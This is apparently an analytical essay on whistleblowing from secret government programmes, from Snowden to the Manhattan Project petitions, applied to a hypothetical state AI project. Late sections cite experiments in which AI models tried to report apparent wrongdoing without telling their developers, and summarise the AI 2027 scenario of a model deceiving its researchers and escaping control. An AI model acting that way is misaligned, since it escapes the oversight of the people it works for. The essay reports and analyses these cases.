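Snowden was a CIA employee before he worked at the NSA for two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. He contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras a month later, before he joined Booz Allen in Hawaii in the spring of 2013. That May, he told his supervisor he needed medical leave and flew to Hong Kong.

On 5 June the Guardian published a secret court order that made Verizon, a telephone company, give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Over the next few days the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, a programme for collecting foreign targets' communications from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June.

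The government charged him with three felonies, two of them under the Espionage Act, that together carried up to 30 years in prison, according to the German broadcaster DW. He flew to Moscow on 23 June and stayed in the airport until Russia granted him asylum on 1 August. He became a Russian citizen in 2022.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) criticises Snowden for fleeing to authoritarian countries instead of facing trial. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received documents from him, replied in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that Snowden was trying to reach Ecuador and that the United States trapped him in Moscow by revoking his passport. Snowden has said he would return for a trial in which he could explain his reasons to the jury, but a judge would probably not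 allow that explanation under the Espionage Act.

### Did Snowden complain first?

In March 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported "clearly problematic programs" to more than ten officials and that none had acted. He later said he had emailed some of his concerns to the NSA's lawyers. On 29 May the agency released what it said was the only such correspondence it had found (Bennett, 2014, *Snowden Correspondence with NSA OGC*).

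Snowden had sent the email on 5 April 2013. He asked about a training slide that seemed to rank presidential orders equally with laws passed by Congress, and said he thought the laws should prevail. An NSA lawyer confirmed that he was right and invited him to call her. She did not recall hearing from him after that. The NSA said that the email did not allege any wrongdoing.

Snowden called the release incomplete. He said he had also written to an NSA compliance office and had objected to the agency's breaking into the private links of American internet companies, but he has never published those messages. His challenge to the NSA's December 2013 statement was stronger. The agency had said it found no evidence of his raising concerns with anyone, and it now had to explain an email that at least touched on the limits of its authority.

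VICE News sued for more than 800 pages of internal records, which show that officials were less certain in private. *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* reports that the agency's general counsel asked for confirmation that there were no other emails to its lawyers. An official replied that the searches had been reasonable but that he could not give "100% assurance". Five days after the release, a senior official apologised to the NSA's director for not having told him about all of Snowden's contacts, which included a face-to-face conversation with someone who had helped handle the email.

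Colleagues told investigators that Snowden had talked about the Constitution and online privacy, but none remembered him criticising a specific NSA programme. The House committee found no evidence that he had told any official that the surveillance was illegal or immoral. The committee reported that in June 2012 he complained to a compliance training officer that a test on surveillance rules, which he had failed, was rigged. It did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, to avoid interfering with a possible trial, and relied on officials who had reviewed the reports of earlier interviews.

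Snowden sent the email about four months after contacting Greenwald, so it can't show that he tried the official channels first. He may have had conversations that left no record, and a colleague who had ignored a warning would have had good reason not to tell the FBI. Even so, his claim to have told more than ten officials rests on his own word. An engineer on a state project who mentioned a worrying test only in conversation could also struggle to prove it later.

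The committee also called Snowden "a serial exaggerator and fabricator", partly because it believed he had lied about having a high-school equivalency diploma. Gellman says he saw the official test report, which shows a score of 3,550 against a pass mark of 2,250. Gellman concedes one of the committee's six examples of dishonesty, the false medical excuse Snowden gave before he left for Hong Kong. The committee's mistakes weaken its attack on Snowden's character, but evidence that he made a complaint is still missing.

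### What protection a contractor had

President Obama said in August 2013 that he had protected intelligence whistleblowers by executive order well before Snowden's leaks. He meant the October 2012 directive, which specifically excluded intelligence contractors such as Snowden, as the Center for Public Integrity pointed out. Hillary Clinton and other public figures later made the same mistake about Snowden's protections, according to The Intercept (2015).

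Contractors had been better protected a few years earlier. From 2008, employees of Pentagon contractors, including those at the NSA, could take a claim of retaliation to a jury. Defence contractors' employees filed only 25 cases by the end of 2012, according to *Busting the Myth of Whistleblower Protections for IC Contractors* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. An act that Obama signed on 2 January 2013 extended protection to most government contractors but exempted the intelligence community. Federal News Network's *Contractors with security clearances lack path to report problems* (2013) described the resulting gap in the month that Snowden's documents appeared.

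POGO says Snowden would therefore have had almost no protection. The House committee disagrees. It points out in a footnote to its report that the exemption did not take effect until July 2013, after Snowden had left, so the older law still covered him while he was at Booz Allen. But that law mainly protected people who reported violations related to a defence contract, and the committee itself says Snowden's objections had nothing to do with one.

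The committee also cites a Pentagon regulation that required contractors to report "questionable activities" and required senior officials to make sure that nobody punished them for it. An intelligence official responsible for whistleblowing told the committee that this regulation would have helped to protect Snowden. But it did not let him sue, so he would have depended on the Pentagon to enforce it. He could also have gone to the intelligence committees under the ICWPA, which covered contractors but did not forbid reprisal. Contractors therefore had some protection, contrary to what Snowden suggested, but it did not come from Obama's directive, as Obama had claimed.

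Stronger whistleblower protection might not have changed the programme, because the people entitled to hear a complaint already knew about it. Judges on the secret surveillance court had been approving the collection of telephone records since 2006, and officials had briefed the intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of one committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing that interpretation.

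On a state AI project, an engineer who reported a failed safety test to the congressional committees would be giving them new information if managers had concealed the result. If the committees had already seen it and accepted the risk, a complaint would probably achieve little.

### The legal results

The disclosure helped opponents of the telephone programme challenge it in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to a different surveillance law, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. After the Guardian published the Verizon order, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the government was collecting its records.

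The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the telephone programme on 23 January 2014. It concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme, and it recommended ending it. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In July 2014 it found surveillance under the law behind PRISM valuable and largely lawful, so its findings did not support Snowden's criticism of every programme he exposed.

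On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in the civil-liberties group's case that the telephone programme was illegal. Section 215 let the government demand records relevant to an authorised investigation. The judges held that this did not allow it to collect everyone's call records on the theory that some might become useful later. They did not order the programme to stop at once, because Congress was already debating it.

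The USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June 2015, ended the bulk collection that November. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government could request only those connected to a particular person, account or device. The act also required the government to declassify important opinions of the surveillance court, at least in summary. The NSA stopped using the replacement programme in 2019 after technical problems caused the agency to receive records it was not entitled to.

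On 2 September 2020 a federal appeals court in California, the Ninth Circuit, also held that the bulk collection had been illegal and said it might well have been unconstitutional. The case concerned Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted with three other men of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Officials had publicly cited his case as proof that the programme worked. The judges read the classified record and said it did not support that claim. They still upheld the convictions, finding that the illegal collection had not tainted the trial evidence.

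The opinion credited Snowden with making the programme public and starting a debate, but it did not affect the charges against him.

### The claimed damage

The House committee says Snowden took about 1.5 million documents and did "tremendous damage" to national security. Its strongest criticism is that the vast majority of the documents had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy, and instead concerned military, defence and intelligence work of interest to foreign governments. Some of what Snowden made public fits this description. While in Hong Kong, for example, he told a local newspaper about American hacking of computers there and in mainland China.

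The 1.5 million figure is officials' estimate of how many documents Snowden took. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of them, or less than 0.1 per cent. Gellman says the total is uncertain, because senior intelligence officials admitted they were assuming Snowden had taken everything he could reach. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone.

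Outsiders can't easily judge the damage. A Pentagon review identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them about military capabilities that the House Intelligence Committee's report blacks out. The committee said American troops would be at greater risk if Russia or China had the information, but it did not publish proof that either country had it. The committee's *Snowden report highlights* also say that Snowden has had contact with Russian intelligence since arriving in Moscow. The evidence for that is secret too, and he denies cooperating with Russia.

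People also disagree about what counts as damage. After Gellman reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, several companies encrypted their own links. The agency lost a source of intelligence, but the companies' customers became safer from every eavesdropper. Gellman accepts that the disclosures did some harm but thinks they did much more good.

Snowden relied on the journalists to decide what to publish. This gave the public some protection, but the journalists still held a great deal of material that had nothing to do with illegal surveillance. The committee doubts that even Snowden knew everything in the collection. His defenders can reasonably credit him with exposing an illegal programme, but that doesn't justify taking unrelated documents.

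### How agencies watched their staff afterwards

The government had begun to tighten internal security before Snowden. In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's disclosures, Obama ordered agencies that handled classified information to set up insider-threat programmes. These look for signs that someone with authorised access may steal secrets, leak them or do other harm. Snowden's disclosures gave agencies a strong reason to spend more on these programmes.

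Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the disclosures, told AI Frontiers what the agency had changed. It treated every member of staff as a potential risk and monitored them for unusual behaviour. Two authorised people had to approve sensitive decisions, and independent auditors looked for violations of security rules. The House committee wanted fewer system administrators to have broad access and told the NSA to apply a two-person rule to the most powerful of them.

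Congress also pressed agencies to replace occasional background checks with continuous evaluation. Before, investigators might re-examine someone with a Top Secret clearance only every five years. Automated checks can now alert security staff to a new arrest or a large debt within days. By late 2021 the Pentagon had enrolled more than three million people with clearances in continuous evaluation. The House committee also asked whether these checks should collect different information to identify potential leakers, whose warning signs might differ from a spy's.

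The changes took years. In August 2016, more than three years after the first disclosures, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had still not fully introduced technology to oversee its most privileged computer users. A state AI project set up now could copy controls that agencies have spent more than a decade improving, and its managers might use AI models to read far more staff messages than human investigators ever could.

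These controls have a sound purpose, since a project with valuable model weights would be reckless to let one person copy them unnoticed. But preparing a lawful complaint can look much like preparing a leak. The hypothetical engineer might search old results, open another team's files and save copies. A monitoring system could flag this before the engineer reached an inspector general. A rule requiring a second signature might force the engineer to seek approval from the manager whose decision was in dispute.

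The monitoring can also pick up a complaint that someone has already made. In 2014 the inspector general of the intelligence community notified Congress that CIA security staff, while monitoring government computers, had read emails about whistleblower complaints. Some of the emails were between congressional staff and the official who ran the intelligence community's whistleblowing programme. The notifications stayed classified until 2018, when Senator Chuck Grassley got them released. They described routine monitoring rather than a deliberate search for complainants, but that might not have reassured an employee named in the emails.

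### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Snowden's documents could help terrorists or foreign governments avoid surveillance, but they did not let a reader recreate the NSA, which depended on access to cables, cooperation from companies and thousands of skilled staff. Evidence from a state AI project could be different, because some of it might give the recipient the dangerous capability itself.

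The clearest example is a model's weights. A whistleblower might think outside experts need the weights to confirm that the model is dangerous, but anyone who obtained a copy could try to train away the model's safeguards. A newspaper could not realistically protect the file from a foreign intelligence service, and nobody could recall the copies once they had spread.

A record of the model's answers usually reveals much less. AI Frontiers describes distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. This normally takes a great many outputs, so a rival could not copy the model from a few pages of conversation. A single answer could still be dangerous if it contained a working attack on a power grid or a method for making a virus more contagious. Removing the technical steps would reduce the danger, but managers could then claim that the answer would not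 have worked.

Snowden's critics could say that he disclosed more than he needed to prove his case. The Verizon order needed little supporting evidence, because it was an official document showing that the government was collecting call records in bulk. If a whistleblower claims that a model can design a weapon, the most convincing proof may be the design itself. Few reporters could tell whether it would work, and showing it to experts would give more people a chance to copy it.

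Even careful editors make mistakes. In January 2014 the New York Times posted an NSA document with improperly applied redactions, and readers uncovered the name of an agency employee and details of a target before the newspaper replaced the file. The same mistake in a document about a biological weapon could be far more serious.

Officials could also exaggerate this risk to keep nearly harmless evidence secret, such as the engineer's two test scores or a memo about a failed test. The scores alone could still encourage a competitor by showing what is possible, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. This effect would be smaller if other laboratories had already published similar results.

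An AI disclosure could therefore do more harm than anything plausibly attributed to Snowden's, though many useful warnings would carry little of that risk. The risk rises sharply if the engineer takes a large collection of files without checking it. A folder of safety tests might contain the misleading scores and, several hundred pages later, a complete attack that the model had written.

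## Whether a leak would come in time

When Snowden's documents appeared in 2013, the NSA had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk for at least seven years. The collection was still running, so the disclosure could help end it. A warning about an AI model could become outdated much faster, because managers might deploy the model or train a stronger one before anyone outside heard about the problem.

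### An equation for keeping secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly secrets come out. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that if hoaxes such as a faked moon landing were real, someone would have exposed them long ago. His formula, published in the journal PLOS ONE, is:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the probability that someone exposes the secret within t years. N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all N people keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes it. Grimes treats this chance as the average number of exposures per year and applies the standard formula for random events to get the chance of at least one exposure in t years.

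To estimate p, he took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the NSA's internet surveillance, he counted 30,000 staff and six years, which gives his lowest estimate of p, about 4.09 in a million. His highest, 245 in a million, comes from the FBI's forensic laboratory, where he counted 500 staff and six years before Frederic Whitehurst, an employee, exposed its unsound methods.

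Suppose 3,000 people know a secret about a state AI project that lasts two years. With the lowest value of p, the expected number of exposures is about 0.0122 a year, or 0.0244 over the two years, which gives a 2.4 per cent chance of at least one.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in two years, lowest p | Chance of exposure in two years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 21% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 65% |
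| 300 | 0.25% | 13% |

If 3,000 people know a secret, the chance of exposure within two years ranges from one in 40 to about two in three, depending on which scandal is used to estimate p. That range is too wide for a forecast. The effect of the number of people who know is clearer, and it matters most for the kind of secret an engineer might want to reveal. Thousands of people might know that a state AI project existed, but perhaps only 20 would know that a particular model had failed a safety test. For 20 people, even the highest p gives only about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in two years.

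### Problems with the estimate

Grimes could study only secrets that came out. If many others stayed secret, his values of p are too high. Hagen (2022) makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* and adds that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many of its staff know a secret. Hagen thinks people dismiss conspiracy theories too readily, but both criticisms are sound.

The second problem makes p too low. Grimes admits that far fewer than 30,000 NSA employees would have known about the surveillance. If only 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher, and the chance that an AI project known to 300 people would be exposed within two years would rise from 0.25 per cent to 21 per cent. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from leaving out undiscovered secrets.

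Some of the dates are also doubtful. The third scandal is the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors in Alabama deceived Black men with syphilis and left them untreated. It began in 1932 and became public in 1972, but Grimes counts only the 25 years after 1947, because he considers the study unethical only from the point when penicillin could have cured the men. Hagen objects that the doctors deceived the men from the start, and that the question is how long the secret lasted. Counting all 40 years lowers p for Tuskegee to about 2.6 in a million, below Grimes's supposed minimum. The FBI figure may be too low, because Grimes dates that exposure to 1998, but Whitehurst's allegations were in the news during O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995.

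The formula has a flaw that caps the chance of exposure in any single year at about 63 per cent, because the part in square brackets is a probability and can't exceed one. Even if a million careless people knew the secret, the formula would give the secret a better than one-in-three chance of surviving the year. The 86 per cent in the table is the most the formula can give for two years. Removing the cap would raise the figure for 3,000 people at the highest p from 65 to 77 per cent, but would barely change the low estimates.

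Readers complained about other mathematical errors within a week of publication. In March 2016 Grimes published a *Correction* because his original formula was wrong when the number of people who know the secret changes over time. It implied that the chance of the secret having come out could fall as those people died. The correction did not affect the version for a constant number, which the table uses.

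Grimes also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that the risk is the same from the first day. Whistleblowers often spend years raising concerns internally first. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had raised objections inside the health service since the 1960s. An engineer who did the same on a two-year project might not go public before the work ended.

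Finally, Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough. Hagen points out that little changed after Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to its network. This was seven years before Snowden's leaks. A group of Black professionals wrote an editorial condemning the Tuskegee study and sent it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, with no result.

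### The leaks from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been accidental, and the history describes many as "loose talk". Investigators followed up even trivial cases. In 1943, when several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder about the Espionage Act.

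About 130,000 people worked on the atomic bomb. If the 1,500 cases cover roughly two years, there were about six leaks a year for every thousand people, which is more than a thousand times Grimes's lowest value of p. Yet the American public did not learn about the bomb until the government announced it in August 1945. Most of the leaks revealed only a fragment, and most of the workers didn't know what they were building, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation notes.

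The Manhattan Project came closest to public exposure on 13 March 1944, when the Cleveland Press printed an article by Jack Raper, who had come across Los Alamos on holiday in New Mexico. The historian Alex Wellerstein reprints the article on his blog, Restricted Data. Raper called Los Alamos a "Forbidden City" and its director a "2nd Einstein", but he could only repeat local rumours about what the scientists were making. Readers learned that a secret laboratory existed, but not enough to judge whether it was dangerous.

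The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept American voters uninformed even as it failed against a determined foreign government. In 1944 officials believed they had stopped any substantial espionage, but Soviet agents had already penetrated the project, as Aftergood (2014) recounts. A state AI project could end up the same way, with a rival government better informed about its safety failures than most members of Congress.

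### How long exposure has taken

The delays below run from the start of each programme to its first substantial exposure. They share the main weakness of Grimes's sample, which is that it cannot include programmes that are still secret.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 1932 | Press report, July 1972 | 40 years |
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | Raper's article, March 1944; official announcement, August 1945 | 19 months; 3 years |
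| FBI campaign against domestic political groups (COINTELPRO) | August 1956 | Burglars took files from an FBI office, March 1971 | 14½ years |
| Secret bombing of Cambodia | March 1969 | New York Times report, May 1969; official confirmation, July 1973 | Under 2 months; over 4 years |
| NSA surveillance without warrants | October 2001 | New York Times report, December 2005 | Just over 4 years |
| CIA secret prisons | Early 2002 | Washington Post report, November 2005 | About 3½ years |
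| NSA's PRISM programme | 2007 | Snowden's documents, June 2013 | About 6 years |

Only the bombing of Cambodia came out within a year, and that leak achieved little until someone could prove what had happened. The Times reported the raids on 9 May 1969. In response, the White House had the FBI tap the phones of officials and reporters. The public paid little attention, and the Air Force kept falsifying its flight records. The Pentagon confirmed the bombing only in 1973, after Hal Knight, a former Air Force officer, told the Senate about the false records.

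Even after an insider decides to talk, disclosure can take months. Ellsberg began copying the Pentagon study about 20 months before the Times published it. Snowden first messaged Greenwald about six months before the first stories appeared. The official route can be as slow. The complaint about Gabbard took 257 days to reach even a few members of Congress.

### The story the Times held

The Times could have exposed the NSA's warrantless surveillance more than a year before it did. Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer, first contacted the reporter Eric Lichtblau in the spring of 2004, according to HuffPost. Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen had a draft before that November's presidential election. For *Anatomy of a Secret*, Greenway (2012) interviewed most of the people involved in the decision to hold the story.

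Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, told the newspaper that the programme was essential to preventing another attack like 11 September 2001. He let Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, visit the agency's headquarters, where officials described foiled plots and internal safeguards. Taubman and Bill Keller, the executive editor, came to believe that publishing might lead to American deaths. Keller also thought the reporters hadn't yet shown that the programme was illegal. Some sources were threatening to take the story to another paper unless it ran before the election, which made Keller suspicious of their motives. Keller says that Risen never doubted the story was true, and that officials confirmed all of it while trying to persuade the newspaper not to print it.

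After that, hardly anyone worked on the story for months. Risen took leave to write a book and put the programme in one of its chapters. Keller says the book helped to reopen the discussion, as did new evidence that officials had fought over the programme's legality. On 5 December 2005 President Bush made a last appeal to the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, in the Oval Office. The plots that officials cited included a man's plan to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with blowtorches, which Sulzberger found laughable. The editors still agreed to wait for further meetings. Then Lichtblau heard that the White House was considering an injunction like the one in 1971, and the Times put the story on its website on 15 December.

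Risen concedes that the delay produced more material, but he and Lichtblau both think the paper should have published in 2004. Hayden still believes it should not have published at all, and says nobody can count the calls his agency failed to intercept as a result. No other newspaper learned of the story in the meantime, so a few editors decided when the public would hear of it. According to WGBH (2014), the decision later led Snowden to take a bigger story elsewhere. Dean Baquet, who became executive editor of the Times in 2014, said he was now "much, much, much more skeptical" of official requests not to publish.

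An editor with a story about a state AI project might find such a request harder to resist, because the officials' claims would be harder to check. A newspaper publisher can see without expert help that blowtorches are a poor way to demolish a bridge. But if officials said that printing the engineer's two hacking scores would show China how to defeat an American model, few editors could tell whether that was true, and most of the independent experts who could judge the claim would lack access to the model.

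### The pace of AI research

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by other groups were closer to four months. Even at the slower rate, the length would grow about tenfold over the period for which the Times held its story, and 64-fold over a two-year project. The trend may not last, and a model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. But a warning about one model could easily appear after its successor had replaced it.

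Some warnings would stay useful for longer. If managers had falsified one model's safety tests, the public would have reason to distrust their tests of the next one. The engineer's two scores could matter less after a year, unless the newer model showed the same gap between its scores.

Automated research could also reduce the number of people who could give a warning. If AI models did most of the coding, testing and analysis, a project that once needed 3,000 informed staff might need only 300. Under Grimes's formula, the chance of exposure would then fall roughly tenfold at his lowest value of p. The remaining staff might understand the whole project better than a larger, compartmented workforce would, but they would also be easier to watch, and a larger share of them would be managers who had chosen to continue.

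The AI models could also become whistleblowers. In experiments, some have tried to report apparent wrongdoing without telling their developers or the organisation using them. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, treat this as a potential leak, because the Pentagon now runs AI models on classified networks. They caution that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to real use, but still want the government to monitor the models and block such attempts. This is sensible security advice, since a model could misread a lawful operation and send secrets to the wrong person. But blocking the models would mean that only people could take a warning outside the project.

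### The leak in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a leak that comes just in time. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. The copies make a year's progress in AI methods every week, and the human staff "can barely follow along". The government has already caught a Chinese spy by wiretapping the company's employees.

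In one fictional scenario, an AI company's safety researchers begin to suspect that its model Agent-4 is deceiving them. Their evidence is ambiguous, because the tools that flag deceptive thoughts also raise false alarms. In October an insider leaks a memo about the danger to the press. The public is furious, and the government puts its own people on a committee overseeing the company. The story then splits into two endings. In one, which the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts, the company shuts Agent-4 down. In the other, the committee lets the work continue and humanity loses control.

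The scenario is fiction but was meant as a forecast, and its prediction of a leak is optimistic. If 300 people knew about the danger, Grimes's formula would give less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure within a month, even with his highest p. Staff who feared for everyone's lives might well be more willing to talk than NSA analysts or FBI chemists. Several AI researchers spoke out in 2026 even though it meant losing their jobs, but none of them risked prison for revealing classified information.

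The fictional newspaper also publishes at once. If its editors had held the story as long as the Times did, it would have appeared in late 2028, about a year after the scenario's AI first outperforms the best humans at every mental task.

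## Whether alarms raised inside secret programmes have stopped them

An insider's warning can work without reaching a newspaper. A warning that stays inside the classified world breaks no law, gives nothing to a foreign government and can go to people who are allowed to see the evidence. In March 2004 a few Justice Department officials stopped part of an NSA programme this way in about three weeks. But a petition from atomic scientists in July 1945 had no effect, and took about two weeks to get from Chicago to the office of the secretary of war.

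### The Franck report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton told his staff at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, of this conclusion. By 11 June seven of them, led by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate in physics, had written a reply.

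*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, perhaps three or four, and that only an international agreement could keep American cities safe after that. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then still use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after Hiroshima.

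Officials stamped the report Secret and altered the copies in ink. One change removed a warning against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone".

According to *False Dissenters* (Kirstein, 2001), a historian's account based on the project's archives, Compton sent the report to Washington on 12 June with a note objecting that delay would cost lives. He also helped to reject its warning as a member of a four-scientist panel, with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, which told the Interim Committee that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". When an aide described the report to Stimson on 26 June, he left out the conditions under which the scientists who wrote it would have accepted an attack, and the committee kept to its plan.

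### The petition that Truman never saw

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In early July he began collecting signatures for a petition to President Truman. In his covering letter, now in the UC San Diego Library, he admitted that the petition had little chance of changing events, but he wanted many scientists to go on record. The first draft ended with a request that Truman not use the bomb "in the present phase of the war".

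The final version, dated 17 July, was milder. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed, including a chief physicist, junior chemists and a technician.

Eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge signed an amended version of Leo Szilard's petition that also asked for a clear warning about the new weapon. The military then stopped the petition from circulating there, saying it revealed the existence of a usable bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. The need-to-know rule also limited the number of signatures, because workers who didn't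 know they were making a bomb had no reason to sign.

Many people who knew about the bomb disagreed with Szilard. Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition asking whether men risking their lives in the Pacific weren't entitled to the weapon. They wanted it used at once if it could save "even a handful of American lives". They also called Szilard's petition a threat to the project's security.

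That month Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave them five choices:

| Choice | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
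| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll is hard to interpret because nobody defined a "military demonstration". Kirstein notes that people often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing cities, and if the voters meant that, 61 per cent accepted something like what happened at Hiroshima. If they meant a limited strike on an isolated base, 85 per cent wanted to try something short of full use first. Compton told his superiors that he too preferred the most popular choice.

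General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. On 19 July Szilard gave it to Compton, with the signatures in a separate envelope meant only for people authorised to open the president's mail. Compton sent it on 24 July to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the first bomb. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, five days before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and then passed it to Stimson's office. Officials there decided that forwarding it to the White House would serve "no useful purpose", partly because Truman was abroad.

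Truman might well have ignored the petition even if he had read it. On 26 July the Allies had published surrender terms, which Japan's government dismissed, so he could have told himself that he had met most of the petition's conditions. But the terms didn't mention an atomic bomb, and the Oak Ridge signatories had specifically asked for a warning about it.

After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition in *Science*. By his account, Manhattan Project officials first agreed that it was no longer secret, then asked him in late August to classify it again and said publishing it would break his contract with the University of Chicago. He complained to the university's chancellor that their definition of "Secret" covered information that might injure "the prestige of any governmental activity". The Franck report appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946 (Kutchesfahani,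 2020, *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*).

*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* recounts that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for evidence against Szilard while the petition was still circulating. Later lists sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, thinks officials drew up the lists for retaliation. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, though the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says many signatories later failed to get clearances for weapons work.

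The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In autumn 1945 many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 created a civilian commission instead.

### The withheld signature of March 2004

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to conduct warrantless surveillance, which included collecting telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Internet metadata show who emailed whom and when, but not what they wrote. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified its "form and legality" each time.

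The White House let very few lawyers know about the programme. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded that the programme's legal basis was badly flawed. He had to ask the White House before telling James Comey, the deputy attorney general. Comey was particularly troubled that the earlier legal analysis meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully informing Congress, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, which several inspectors general issued in 2009.

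The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March 2004. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify a renewal. On 10 March Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign, and he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's approval instead. On 12 March the companies supplying the data received letters about the change, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

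The missing signature therefore didn't stop the programme for even a day. The law had never required one, although the inspectors general wrote that the signature gave the programme "a sense of legitimacy" (quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report*, 2009). Bush also tried to authorise past collection retroactively, but this did not satisfy the Justice Department's leaders, according to History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown*.

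The threat of resignations led Bush to change the programme. Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller were both ready to resign, and several colleagues would have followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Bush met both men on 12 March. A week later he withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped collecting it on 26 March, according to emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013), which draws on the leaked draft.

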